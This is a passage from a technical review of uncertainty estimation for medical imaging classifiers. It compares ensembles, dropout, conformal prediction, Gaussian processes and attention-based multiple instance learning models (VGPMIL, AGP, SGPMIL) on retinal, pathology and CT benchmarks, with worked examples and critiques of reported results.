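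$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N H(p_n)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{remainder}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $p_n$ is the prediction of network $n$ and $\bar p$ is the average of all $N$ predictions. If two networks both give a tumour probability of 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and all of it counts as aleatoric. If one gives 10% and the other 90%, the average is still 50%, but each network has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The same formula works for dropout samples.

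*Variational Bayesian networks* make the weights themselves random. Each weight gets a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, and training maximises the same kind of bound as the sparse GP does, with the weights $w$ in place of the values at the inducing points:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\bigl[\log p(y \mid w)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr]$$

Variational inference over a network's weights doubles the number of parameters, and each prediction still averages several passes with newly sampled weights. A full covariance matrix is practical for a sparse GP with 512 inducing points but not for a network with 25 million weights, so the usual version treats all the weights as independent. Developers also often scale down the KL term to get acceptable accuracy, and the fitted distribution $q$ then no longer approximates the posterior of the stated model.

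### Evidential networks

An *evidential network* aims to get both kinds of uncertainty from a single pass. For each of $K$ diagnoses it outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities, and give

$$p_k = \frac{e_k+1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^K (e_k+1)$$

With two diagnoses and evidence of 40 for each, the probability of each is 50% and the uncertainty $u$ is 0.02, which is appropriate for an ambiguous image of a familiar kind. With no evidence for either, the probabilities are still 50% but $u$ is 1. Zou and colleagues recommended this approach in 2023 because dropout is slow and gives a different answer each time. Its weakness is that the training labels give the correct diagnosis but not the amount of evidence in the image. The network therefore has to learn the amounts indirectly,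 and nothing forces them towards zero for an unfamiliar image. *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to sampling and fits the Dirichlet distribution to dropout outputs.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* can be applied to the output of any of these methods. It returns a set of diagnoses, with a guarantee about how often such sets contain the true one.

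Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of skin into melanoma, mole and keratosis, and the developer wants sets of diagnoses that include the true one 80% of the time. The developer calibrates with nine labelled photographs that were not used in training. Each photograph's score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true diagnosis. The sorted scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. The cut-off is the score at rank $\lceil (9+1) \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, which is 0.60. The set for a new photograph includes every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.60, meaning a probability of at least 0.40. If the classifier gives melanoma 0.48, mole 0.45 and keratosis 0.07, the set is melanoma and mole. If it gives mole 0.93, the set is mole alone. Probabilities of 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27 produce an empty set, which the method allows.

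If the new photograph and the nine calibration photographs are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of the ten was equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest calibration score. This guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated. It fails if the new photograph comes from a new scanner, or if the calibration set contains many photographs of the same few patients.

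Even when the coverage guarantee holds, it is an average over patients. For example, a screening programme might have 1,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer. Prediction sets that contain the correct diagnosis for 880 of the 900 healthy people but only 20 of the 100 with cancer reach exactly 90% coverage, yet miss 80% of the cancers. A separate cut-off for each diagnosis would fix this example if there were enough calibration images of each. But coverage can also be low in any subgroup, such as one defined by age, skin colour or camera, and no set of cut-offs covers every way of grouping patients. A doctor therefore can't treat 90% as the probability that a particular patient's set contains the correct diagnosis.

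*Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), which shares its main title with the satellite study, tested conformal prediction on photographs of the retina. With a 90% target, coverage ranged from 86% to 95% across diseases and models. Coverage near the target is unsurprising because the calibration images were a random fifth of the test pool, so exchangeability held almost by design. Coverage also doesn't show whether the prediction sets were useful, since every task had only two answers and a set containing both "disease" and "no disease" is always correct but uninformative. Jebeli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically examine set size.

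### Head-to-head comparisons

The best-known early benchmark is for diabetic retinopathy. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 35,126 photographs from EyePACS, then tested them on 42,670 more from the same collection and on 2,929 from APTOS, an Indian dataset with different cameras and patients. They removed the images the networks were most uncertain about, as if referring them to an expert, and scored the networks on the rest. The table gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) for four of their twelve methods.

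| Method | EyePACS, none referred | EyePACS, 70% referred | APTOS, none referred | APTOS, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.874 | 0.949 | 0.922 | 0.554 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.914 | 0.974 | 0.940 | 0.653 |
| Deep ensemble (3 networks) | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.942 | 0.674 |
| Variational network | 0.833 | 0.882 | 0.914 | 0.930 |

Dropout did best on EyePACS and the variational network did worst, but on APTOS the variational network did best by a wide margin after referral. A different variational version classified only 74% of EyePACS test images correctly, whereas labelling every eye healthy would have been correct for 81%.

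On APTOS, referring half the images raised the deep ensemble's accuracy from 87.5% to 92.4%, whereas random referral would have left it unchanged. Band and colleagues' conclusion that the uncertainty of most methods was no better than random referral there is therefore too harsh. AUC can fall while accuracy rises because the remaining images have probabilities near 0 or 1, so a diseased eye that the network misclassifies ranks below nearly all the healthy ones.

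The plain network in that benchmark was also a weak baseline. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification* (Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues, 2022) compared a strongly regularised plain network with nine approximate Bayesian methods. On EyePACS, the plain network's AUC was 0.950, against 0.957 for dropout and 0.958 for a deep ensemble. With half the images referred, the AUCs were 0.974, 0.984 and 0.979. Referral also raised the AUC of every EyePACS-trained model on photographs from a Finnish hospital, but lowered it for all of them on APTOS. When the models predicted all five severity grades, referral by entropy no longer helped on the Finnish images, but a new score that accounted for how far apart the confused grades were did.

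*Benchmarking Common Uncertainty Estimation Methods with Histopathological Images under Domain Shift* (Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues, 2023) compares methods for classifying patches from 50 lymph-node slides from five Dutch clinics. Each method's score is its average accuracy as more and more of the uncertain patches are removed. On slides from scanners absent from training, the plain network scored 0.940, dropout 0.961, and the deep ensemble and the variational network 0.964 each. On slides from the training clinics, the plain network scored 0.906, dropout 0.886, the variational network 0.895, and the ensemble 0.918. Averaging one network's predictions over randomly altered copies of each patch scored 0.932 on these slides. The plain network and the ensemble were the best calibrated on unfamiliar scanners. When training labels were deliberately corrupted, dropout and variational networks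 often did worse than the plain network.

Mehrtens and colleagues recommend ensembles because they were the most consistent method. The results are enough to show that, but not to rank the methods more finely, because the test set for the training clinics had only six slides, two per clinic. Its thousands of patches therefore came from very few patients.

Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology*, extended dropout-based uncertainty estimates to whole slides. Their network distinguished two types of lung cancer after training on 941 slides. It made 30 dropout passes for each patch, discarded patches with a standard deviation above a threshold, and averaged the rest. A second threshold marked whole slides as high or low confidence. They set both thresholds within the training data,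 whereas earlier studies had chosen theirs after seeing the validation results.

Dolezal and colleagues tested their models on 416 patients from other institutions. A model without uncertainty estimates was right for 85.3% of them, while accuracy was 97.5% among the patients whom the dropout model marked as high confidence. This is good evidence that dropout can detect errors in new hospitals, though it left up to a third of patients without an answer. It isn't evidence that dropout detects errors better than the plain predicted probability does, because the two figures come from different groups of patients, and excluding the cases with probabilities nearest 50% would also raise accuracy. The dropout model was also run on 4,015 slides of tumours that were neither of the two types. It marked 78.5% as low confidence and gave a confident wrong answer for the other 862.

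Recent comparisons are larger but no more decisive. Jebeli and colleagues tested three models on three diseases, using over 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 datasets. They ranked the images by uncertainty, kept the most certain ones, and averaged the error rate over all fractions kept. The standard deviation of an ensemble did worse than the plain softmax probability in all nine combinations of disease and model. For glaucoma with one model, the average error was 0.106 for the ensemble and 0.078 for the plain probability. Averaging over 20 randomly altered copies of each photograph reduced the glaucoma error to 0.042, but the same method raised the error for diabetic retinopathy from 0.167 to 0.184.

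Jebeli and colleagues built their ensemble by freezing the network and training only a linear final layer, five times over. The training loss for such a layer has essentially one minimum, so the five copies end up much alike wherever they start. Ensembles of complete networks might do better, but this comparison is the relevant one for a developer who works with frozen embeddings. Neither dropout nor the ensemble fixed calibration. For age-related macular degeneration, the calibration error was 0.257 for the plain probability, 0.264 for dropout and 0.270 for the ensemble. A likely reason is that training gave the rare diseased images extra weight, which inflates the probability of disease, and averaging inflated probabilities leaves them inflated.

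None of these benchmarks included a GP. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) compared dropout, ensembles and a combination of the two on brain tumours, also without a GP. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026) did include the spectral-normalised GP, which puts a GP output layer on a network constrained to preserve distances. They graded prostate biopsies (PANDA) and looked for metastases in lymph nodes (CAMELYON16 and 17), using whole slides and pathology networks with frozen weights. The table shows the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are right, and the log loss, which is the average negative log probability of the correct label (lower is better).

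| Method | PANDA: F1, log loss | CAMELYON16: F1, log loss | CAMELYON17: F1, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier on one network (Virchow2) | 72.8%, 0.580 | 96.3%, 0.148 | 79.8%, 0.586 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 72.3%, 0.563 | 95.2%, 0.159 | 79.0%, 0.686 |
| Deep ensemble | 73.8%, 0.538 | 95.8%, 0.121 | 79.5%, 0.603 |
| Evidential network | 61.4%, 0.836 | 95.8%, 0.161 | 80.2%, 0.695 |
| Spectral-normalised GP | 74.4%, 0.569 | 96.0%, 0.168 | 69.1%, 0.796 |

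Of the uncertainty methods, the GP had the best F1 score on PANDA and by far the worst on CAMELYON17. Its probabilities compared less well than its classifications, with a higher log loss than the deep ensemble on all three datasets. Dropout and the ensemble had an advantage because Tchokponhoue and colleagues built them on whichever pathology network scored best on the test set, but that can hardly explain the ten-point gap in F1 on CAMELYON17. The plain classifier had a lower log loss on CAMELYON17 than every uncertainty method.

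### The case for and against a Gaussian process

The strongest reason to use a GP is that its uncertainty depends explicitly on distance from the training data. In the other methods, uncertainty comes from disagreement between predictions or from a learned output, and neither has to grow with distance. Suppose an embedding lies ten times further out than any training image, in a direction where all five members of an ensemble predict tumour. Each member's probability is then close to 100%, so the ensemble shows almost no uncertainty. At the same point, the variance of an RBF-kernel GP returns to its prior value.

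Some results fit this argument. In the satellite study, a sparse GP on frozen embeddings roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, with about the same accuracy. Zheng and colleagues report calibration errors up to 88% lower than those of a variational GP and neural networks, though that figure comes from the most favourable comparison. They report the largest gains at hospitals outside the training data.

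Small samples also favour a GP, because the marginal likelihood can set its few parameters without held-out data. Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both need a calibration set. The ADHD study by Lim and colleagues had 58 boys, so setting aside a fifth for calibration would give 12 scores. The conformal cut-off for 95% coverage would then be the 13th smallest score. Since there is no 13th score, every prediction set would have to contain both diagnoses.

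Speed is a weaker argument for using a GP. A sparse or spectral-normalised GP needs one pass through the network, compared with 30 for the dropout model of Dolezal and colleagues. But when the embedding is frozen, dropout and ensembles can also be confined to the final layer, so the extra passes add very little computation.

The GP's distances are only as good as the embedding, and its approximate posterior can be too narrow, as the variational fit showed. An ensemble can at least vary the embedding, which gives some protection when one network fails to separate two tissues. A GP on a single frozen network lacks that protection. Tchokponhoue and colleagues combined five different pathology networks, trained to agree with one another, and got a log loss of 0.489 on PANDA, better than any result in the table.

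There are also few medical comparisons of GPs with other methods. The 2022 review includes two GP studies and reports both as unfavourable to GPs. In one, Leibig and colleagues found that dropout gave higher accuracy than a GP after referral for diabetic retinopathy. The other is the retinal study by Toledo-Cortés and colleagues, judged unfavourable because the GP's standard deviations were similar for true and false positives. Two studies of the same disease, both using older networks, are too little evidence to show whether GPs are worse than the alternatives.

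Few pathology evaluations measure calibration. *PRISM* (2026) calls THUNDER, which covers 23 pretrained pathology networks, the most comprehensive exception. Anyone who fits a GP to frozen embeddings should therefore also fit a linear classifier with temperature scaling to the same embeddings. This takes minutes, and in several of these benchmarks the more elaborate methods beat a plain network only slightly or not at all.

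## From patches to a whole slide or scan

A GP fitted to patch embeddings gives a probability for each patch, but the pathologist needs one for the whole slide. A scanned slide of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels holds about 9,500 squares of 512 by 512 pixels. Labelling them all would take a pathologist 13 hours at five seconds each, whereas the hospital's records already contain a diagnosis for the slide. Computed tomography (CT) has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a head scan is a stack of a few dozen slices. Wu, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Combining Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning and Gaussian Processes for CT Hemorrhage Detection* that software can even extract the scan's label from the radiologist's report.

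Multiple instance learning (MIL) trains on these slide or scan labels alone. Its basic assumption is that a slide is positive if at least one of its patches is positive. If $y_i$ is 1 for a tumour patch and 0 for a normal one, the label of a slide with $K$ patches is

$$T = \max(y_1, \dots, y_K)$$

A negative slide label therefore means that every patch is negative, whereas a positive label means only that at least one patch contains tumour. The training algorithm has to infer which patches those might be.

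The assumption suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether a lymph node contains a metastasis, better than it suits grading. Pathologists grade a prostate biopsy on the appearance and quantity of its cancerous tissue, so the grade belongs to the slide as a whole. *SGPMIL* extends the assumption by giving a slide grade $c$ if any patch has grade $c$, but this doesn't determine the slide's grade when two patches have different grades.

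### Classifying patches and taking the maximum

One way is to classify patches with a GP and combine the results by taking their maximum. Kim and De la Torre did this in *Multiple Instance Learning via Gaussian Processes* (2014) by passing the largest latent value in the slide through the sigmoid. They approximated the maximum because its sharp corners make exact inference infeasible.

Haussmann, Hamprecht and Kandemir (2017), in *Variational Bayesian Multiple Instance Learning With Gaussian Processes*, found a more convenient form, which later work calls VGPMIL. The model gives the slide's label a probability of $H/(H+1)$ if it equals the maximum of the patch labels and $1/(H+1)$ if it does not. With the usual $H = 100$, these are 99% and 1%. Training then alternates between two steps. It estimates the probability $q_i$ that each patch is tumour, and it refits a sparse GP to these estimates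 as if they were labels. The first step is

$$q_i = \sigma\bigl(m_i \pm \log H \,(1 - r_i)\bigr)$$

where $m_i$ is the patch's current latent mean and $r_i$ is the estimated probability that at least one other patch on the slide is tumour. The sign is plus for a positive slide and minus for a negative one.

When $m_i = 0$, the GP gives patch $i$ a tumour probability of 0.5. If no other patch on the slide is suspicious, this probability drops to 0.01 when the slide is negative and rises to 0.99 when it is positive, because a positive label has to come from at least one tumour patch. If another patch on the positive slide is certainly tumour, that patch already accounts for the label, so the probability stays at 0.5.

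VGPMIL also replaces the sigmoid with a lower bound to keep the updates simple. *Hyperbolic Secant Representation of the Logistic Function* (Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues, 2024) shows that an exact rewriting of the sigmoid leads to the same updates, so using it instead makes no practical difference.

For a new slide, the GP gives each patch a tumour probability $p_i$, and the slide's probability is the chance that at least one patch is positive:

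$$p_{\text{slide}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i)$$

Small errors accumulate under this formula. A scan with 40 normal slices, each given a 2% probability of bleeding, gets a 55% probability of bleeding overall. For a slide of 10,000 normal patches to stay below 10%, each patch's probability must be about one in 100,000 or lower. Few classifiers are calibrated nearly that finely, so the product rule is much better suited to a CT scan than to a pathology slide.

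To get a standard deviation as well, Castro-Macías and colleagues draw a latent value for every patch, compute the slide's probability, and repeat. They draw each patch's value independently, which can give badly wrong results when patches resemble each other. Suppose a scan has 40 nearly identical slices of an unfamiliar kind, each with a latent mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2. The GP gives similar images correlated latent values, so the 40 values should rise and fall together. The table compares drawing one shared value with drawing 40 separate ones.

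| Draws | Mean probability of bleeding | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One value shared by all slices | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| A separate value for each slice | 0.94 | 0.06 |

When values for the 40 slices are drawn separately, a few nearly always come out high, and one high value is enough to make the scan positive. The classifier therefore reports a bleed with 94% probability and a small spread, even though it has almost no information about this scan. A GP supplies the covariances needed to draw the values jointly instead, and the extra computation for 40 slices is trivial.

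### The CT haemorrhage study

Wu and colleagues used VGPMIL to detect bleeding inside the skull. They first trained a convolutional network on 1,000 head scans, with one label per scan. The network included an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each slice. They then discarded this layer, took eight features per slice from the network, and fitted VGPMIL to them with 200 inducing points in under two minutes. When they trained the network without the attention layer, the final model's AUC for scans fell from 0.964 to 0.913.

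An AUC of 0.964 is high, but accuracy on the 150 test scans was only 78.0%. The model detected about 70 of the 72 scans with bleeding and wrongly flagged about 30 of the 78 normal ones. If the scores of the two groups had Gaussian distributions of equal variance, an AUC of 0.964 would allow about 90% accuracy at the best cut-off. The model therefore ranked the scans well but gave normal scans probabilities that were too high. The product rule would have this effect, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the attention network alone had almost the same accuracy (78.1%) and precision.

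For single slices, VGPMIL had a precision of 0.904 and found 66% of the slices with bleeding. The network's attention weights, when used to label slices, had a precision of 0.705 and found 86%. The two F1 scores, 0.786 and 0.773, are close, though Wu and colleagues count VGPMIL's result as an improvement. A radiologist who wants help locating a bleed may prefer the attention weights because they miss fewer slices with bleeding. On CQ500, a collection of 490 scans from India, the scan-level AUC was 0.906, compared with 0.94 and 0.96 for earlier networks trained on slice labels.

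Wu and colleagues give uncertainty as a reason to use a GP in medicine only indirectly, by citing the GP's resistance to overfitting, and they report neither standard deviations nor calibration. Their study is evidence that a GP can learn about slices from scan labels, but it doesn't test whether the GP's uncertainty is any good. Pérez-Cano, Wu and colleagues later criticised the two-stage training, arguing that features learned for the attention layer are suboptimal for the GP.

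### Letting a Gaussian process set the weights

Most recent slide classifiers don't use patch labels. They follow a design that Ilse, Tomczak and Welling proposed in 2018, which gives each patch an attention weight, averages the patch features using these weights, and classifies the average. A patch with a weight near zero has almost no influence on the diagnosis. In the original design, a small neural network computes the weights, and the same slide always gets the same weights.

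Schmidt, Morales-Álvarez and Molina (2023) replaced that small network with a GP in *Probabilistic Attention Based on Gaussian Processes for Deep Multiple Instance Learning*. Their model, the Attention Gaussian Process (AGP), processes a slide as follows.

1. A convolutional network and further layers turn each patch into 64 features, $h_i$.
2. Another layer compresses these to 32 numbers between 0 and 1.
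3. A sparse GP with 64 inducing points takes the 32 numbers and returns a distribution over the patch's latent value $f_i$, which here measures the patch's importance instead of its diagnosis.
4. The software draws one value of $f_i$ for every patch on the slide and converts them to weights that sum to 1:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

5. It computes the weighted average $\sum_i a_i h_i$, and a final layer turns this average into a probability for each diagnosis.
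6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until it has 20 sets of probabilities.

The mean of the 20 sets is the prediction. Each diagnosis also has a standard deviation over its 20 values, and the slide's uncertainty is the average of these standard deviations. Sampling adds little time because the patch features stay the same throughout. Attention and classification take under 0.1 seconds per slide, far less than extracting the features.

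AGP can in principle be trained end to end, but a whole slide has too many patches for that. In the slide experiments, Schmidt and colleagues therefore trained the convolutional network first, using slide labels, and then kept it fixed. This leaves AGP open to much of Pérez-Cano and colleagues' criticism of two-stage training.

The standard deviation can distinguish two slides that have the same mean tumour probability. Suppose four samples give probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for one slide, and 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52 for another. Both means are 0.50, but the standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.014 respectively.

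Suppose half of the first slide's patches lie in a region that looks like tumour and have a score of 2 before the sigmoid, while the other half lie in a region that looks benign and have a score of −2. The diagnosis then depends on which half gets more weight. If the difference between the two halves' latent values has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, moving it one standard deviation either way shifts the slide's probability from 0.50 to 0.28 or 0.72. On the second slide, the patches all look similar and borderline, so the weighting hardly affects the result.

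Schmidt and colleagues show the first kind of doubt with handwritten digits. They grouped digits into sets of nine and labelled a set positive if it contained a zero. One negative set included a 9 that looked like a zero because part of its line was missing. AGP gave this digit a high weight and wrongly classified the set as positive, both with large standard deviations. Over the whole test, the average standard deviation was 0.006 for correctly classified sets and 0.065 for misclassified ones.

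### Doubt that never reaches the slide

AGP's standard deviation measures only how much the diagnosis changes when the weights change. The network that produces the features and the layer that makes the diagnosis are both fixed, so the 20 samples do not reflect uncertainty from any source other than the weights.

This causes trouble with a slide full of similar patches. Write each patch's features as the slide's plain average $\bar h$ plus a deviation $d_i$. Because the weights sum to 1,

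$$\sum_i a_i h_i = \bar h + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

If the patches are nearly identical, every $d_i$ is close to zero and the weighted average stays close to $\bar h$ whatever the weights are. All 20 samples then give almost the same probabilities. For example, a slide may consist almost entirely of a lymphoma missing from the training set. The GP may correctly assign every patch its maximum variance, but if the final layer gives these features a 97% probability of a diagnosis it was trained on, AGP reports 97% with a standard deviation near zero.

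Some of the uncertainty disappears even when the patches differ. Adding the same constant to every $f_i$ multiplies the numerator and denominator of $a_i$ by the same factor, so the weights depend only on differences between the patches' latent values. When a whole slide is unfamiliar, for example because of a new stain, the uncertainty its patches share cancels out.

Step 2 may weaken the signal even earlier. Its sigmoid compresses a patch's features into numbers between 0 and 1, however extreme they are, so an image far outside the training data can end up close to an inducing point. This may make the variance less sensitive to unfamiliar tissue. Schmidt and colleagues used the sigmoid because it made the weights easier to learn. When they replaced it with an activation function with no upper limit, training became unstable and agreement with the pathologists fell from 0.847 to 0.675 on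 their smaller dataset.

A developer can test for this by building an artificial slide from a thousand copies of one unfamiliar patch and checking the standard deviation. It would also help to report the patches' latent variances separately, since they are available before the weights cancel anything. This would make it easier to spot a slide with a small standard deviation but large latent variances everywhere.

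### AGP on prostate biopsies

Schmidt and colleagues tested AGP mainly on the 10,616 biopsies of PANDA, graded from 0 (no cancer) to 5. They measured agreement with the pathologists' grades using quadratic kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It penalises each error by the square of its size in grades. On the 1,794 test slides, AGP's kappa was 0.817. Ordinary attention with an extra gating step scored 0.816, and a plain average of the patches scored 0.803. With standard errors of 0.003 to 0.004, AGP and gated attention are tied, so the reason to choose AGP on this dataset is its uncertainty estimates.

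The average standard deviation was 0.029 on correctly graded slides and 0.046 on wrongly graded ones. These values look small partly because they are averages over six grades. If the prediction for a slide varies between two grades, each with a standard deviation of 0.09, and the other four grades have a standard deviation of zero, the slide's uncertainty is 0.03.

When Schmidt and colleagues kept only the slides with a standard deviation below 0.02, kappa rose from 0.817 to 0.864. They do not state what share of slides this leaves, so the gain is hard to judge. A kappa of 0.864 would be much more useful if it covered 80% of the slides than if it covered 20%. The average standard deviation for correctly classified slides is above the cut-off, so the rule excludes correct slides as well as wrong ones.

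Kappa can also rise without any gain in accuracy, because it measures errors relative to the spread of the grades and so tends to be higher in a set with many slides at the extremes. If AGP is least certain about the middle grades, discarding uncertain slides leaves a larger share of healthy tissue and grade 5 cancer, and kappa goes up even if the typical error stays the same size. Plain accuracy at several uncertainty cut-offs, with the share of slides kept at each, would show whether AGP grades the remaining slides more accurately.

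The external test shows both problems. Schmidt and colleagues applied the models trained on PANDA to SICAPv2, a set of 155 biopsies. AGP's kappa was 0.920, higher than on PANDA, but the plain average of patches reached 0.911. About half of the SICAPv2 slides are healthy or grade 5, compared with 39% in PANDA, which probably explains part of the increase.

| Test set | Average standard deviation, correct | Average standard deviation, wrong | Gap |
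|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA | 0.029 | 0.046 | 0.017 |
| SICAPv2 | 0.045 | 0.051 | 0.006 |

Schmidt and colleagues note that uncertainty rose on the unfamiliar dataset, which shows that a change of dataset can affect AGP's output when the slides are varied enough. But the gap in uncertainty between correctly classified and misclassified slides shrank by about two thirds. Correctly classified slides from SICAPv2 had nearly the same standard deviation, on average, as misclassified slides from PANDA. A cut-off chosen on PANDA to catch errors would therefore send many correctly classified SICAPv2 slides for review.

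AGP's clearest advantage in classification came from a different experiment, in which it trained on fewer than 100 SICAPv2 slides at a time. Its kappa was 0.847, compared with 0.814 for gated attention. Schmidt and colleagues tried several settings on the same dataset and reported the best, so part of this lead may be luck. Changing one setting, the number of inducing points, from 64 to 128 lowered kappa to 0.689.

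### Sigmoid weights

*SGPMIL* keeps AGP's basic design but makes three changes. It replaces the weights that sum to 1 with a separate sigmoid for each patch, so every patch in a large tumour can have a weight near 1. It makes the mean latent value a linear function of the patch's features, where AGP uses a constant. It also drops the covariances between patches and draws each patch's latent value independently, which reduced training time from 31 seconds to 9 and prediction time from 6 seconds to 1. The patch features come from UNI, a pretrained pathology network.

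The first change might seem to fix the slide of identical patches. With sigmoid weights, the slide's features are the sum

$$\sum_i \sigma(f_i)\,h_i \approx \Bigl(\sum_i \sigma(f_i)\Bigr)\,\bar h$$

and the total weight in brackets can vary between samples, which it could not do in AGP. The third change undoes most of this. Suppose a slide has 1,000 identical patches, each with a latent mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If all the patches shared the same latent value, as the kernel implies, the total weight would have a standard deviation of 42% of its mean. With independent draws, high and low weights balance out and the figure is 1.3%. For a final layer whose score is proportional to the total weight, a tumour probability of 97% would then vary by about a tenth of a percentage point.

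Restoring the covariances would only partly help. The total weight is always positive, so it can change the size of the slide's feature vector but not its direction. With the same simple final layer and two diagnoses, a slide that scores as tumour in one sample of the weights scores as tumour in all of them, and the tumour probability can approach 50% but never fall below it. For a uniform, unfamiliar slide, uncertainty about the diagnosis would have to come from the final layer, which is fixed in both models.

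The sum also makes the score depend on the amount of tissue. Under the simple final layer, doubling the amount of the same tissue doubles the score, which would raise a biopsy's tumour probability from 85% to 97%. More tissue can justify more confidence, but patches from the same tumour are far from independent evidence. SGPMIL's trained layers may learn to compensate for this. Testing the model on half of each slide's patches would show whether they do.

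### How well calibrated the slide probabilities are

*SGPMIL* compares slide-level calibration using the adaptive calibration error, a version of the expected calibration error whose bins hold equal numbers of predictions. The next table gives the results from the paper's supplement for detecting metastases in CAMELYON16. ABMIL, the attention design of Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, computes fixed weights, as do CLAM, TransMIL and DGRMIL.

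| Method | Balanced accuracy | Adaptive calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| BayesMIL | 0.976 | 0.020 |
| SGPMIL | 0.980 | 0.021 |
| CLAM | 0.978 | 0.021 |
| TransMIL | 0.962 | 0.029 |
| ABMIL | 0.964 | 0.032 |
| DGRMIL | 0.960 | 0.045 |
| AGP | 0.883 | 0.069 |
| MixMIL | 0.960 | 0.430 |

SGPMIL's error is less than a third of AGP's. BayesMIL has the lowest error, but it beats SGPMIL by only 0.001, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.38). CLAM, which has no posterior to sample from, is level with SGPMIL. The test set has 129 slides, so 98% accuracy means about three are wrong, and one more mistake would change accuracy by 0.008. These results are enough to separate AGP and MixMIL from the rest but not to rank the top three, and there is no evidence in them that a distribution over attention weights improves the slide's probabilities.

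AGP's poor results should be treated with some caution, because *SGPMIL* ran it with 80 inducing points and Schmidt and colleagues had already found training unstable at 128. MixMIL shows that a model can be accurate but poorly calibrated. It classified 96% of the slides correctly but had a calibration error of 0.430, which a model would have if nearly all its probabilities were just on the correct side of 50%.

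*SGPMIL* also tested its changes to AGP one at a time. Sigmoid weights alone lowered the calibration error from 0.069 to 0.049, and the linear mean alone lowered it to 0.027. Once the linear mean and the independent draws were in place, choosing the sigmoid over weights that sum to 1 changed the error by only 0.003, less than the variation between training runs. The linear mean, the most conventional part of the model, sets the average weights much as an ordinary attention layer would, and the GP adds a correction and a variance. Most of the gain in calibration thus seems to come from better average weights rather than better uncertainty about them.

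The version with sigmoid weights, a linear mean and full covariances had an error of 0.065, which varied by 0.045 between runs. Computing with the full covariance matrix is prone to numerical problems, so the independent draws probably helped by stabilizing training. However, they don't capture the uncertainty that similar patches share.

SGPMIL had the highest accuracy on the two datasets with more than two classes, PANDA and the breast-tumour collection BRACS, leading by 3.3 percentage points on both. It ranked second in calibration on each.

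Unlike the two GP models, BayesMIL adds random noise to the layers that process the features and to the final classifier, as well as modelling the attention weights. Its sampled predictions can therefore differ even when all the patches in a slide are identical. They may not differ more when the tissue is unfamiliar, because the noise is not tied to distance from the training data. If a GP replaced the final layer and took the slide's averaged features as input, its sampled predictions could differ on a slide of identical patches and would differ more on unfamiliar tissue.

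### Reading the weights as a map

Both GP models also produce a map of the slide that shows which patches had high weights and how much the weights varied. Schmidt and colleagues compare such maps with tumour outlines drawn by a pathologist. In one biopsy, the high weights cover the tumour well. In another, AGP gives the correct grade but assigns low weights to large parts of the tumour, because the other patches were enough for the diagnosis. A pathologist who assumed that low-weight tissue was healthy would miss those parts.

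*SGPMIL* treats the weights as tumour probabilities for single patches and checks them against the outlines in CAMELYON16. The AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.953 for AGP, and the patch-level calibration error was 0.051, compared with 0.080. On BRACS the AUCs were 0.920 and 0.822, respectively. These are strong results for models that never saw a patch label, but they depend on the details of the model's design, because training optimises the weights only for a correct slide diagnosis. With sigmoid weights but without the linear mean, slide probabilities were well calibrated (error 0.049) but patch probabilities were very poorly calibrated (0.320).

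Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging*, use a distribution over attention values that includes interactions between patches, for both slides and CT scans. This suits a map because tumour patches usually lie next to other tumour patches. Their uncertainty maps show where a patch's contribution is uncertain, which cannot be seen from a single number for the slide.

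Attention also varies over the course of training, which none of these samples capture. In *ASMIL*, Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) followed four attention-based methods through training on two slide datasets and found that the attention weights kept shifting from one pass through the data to the next without settling. Two copies of a model saved a few passes apart could therefore highlight different tissue on the same slide. A posterior fitted in a single run describes uncertainty around one set of trained layers, so its standard deviation can be small even when the next copy would disagree. Comparing the attention maps from several saved copies takes little extra work and can reveal such disagreement.

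## Measuring calibration on slides and patients

To check whether a classifier's probabilities match observed frequencies, an evaluator has to decide what counts as one case, keep the test patients out of training, and summarise the results in a few numbers. Each step can change the measured calibration by more than the difference between the methods being compared.

### One case per decision

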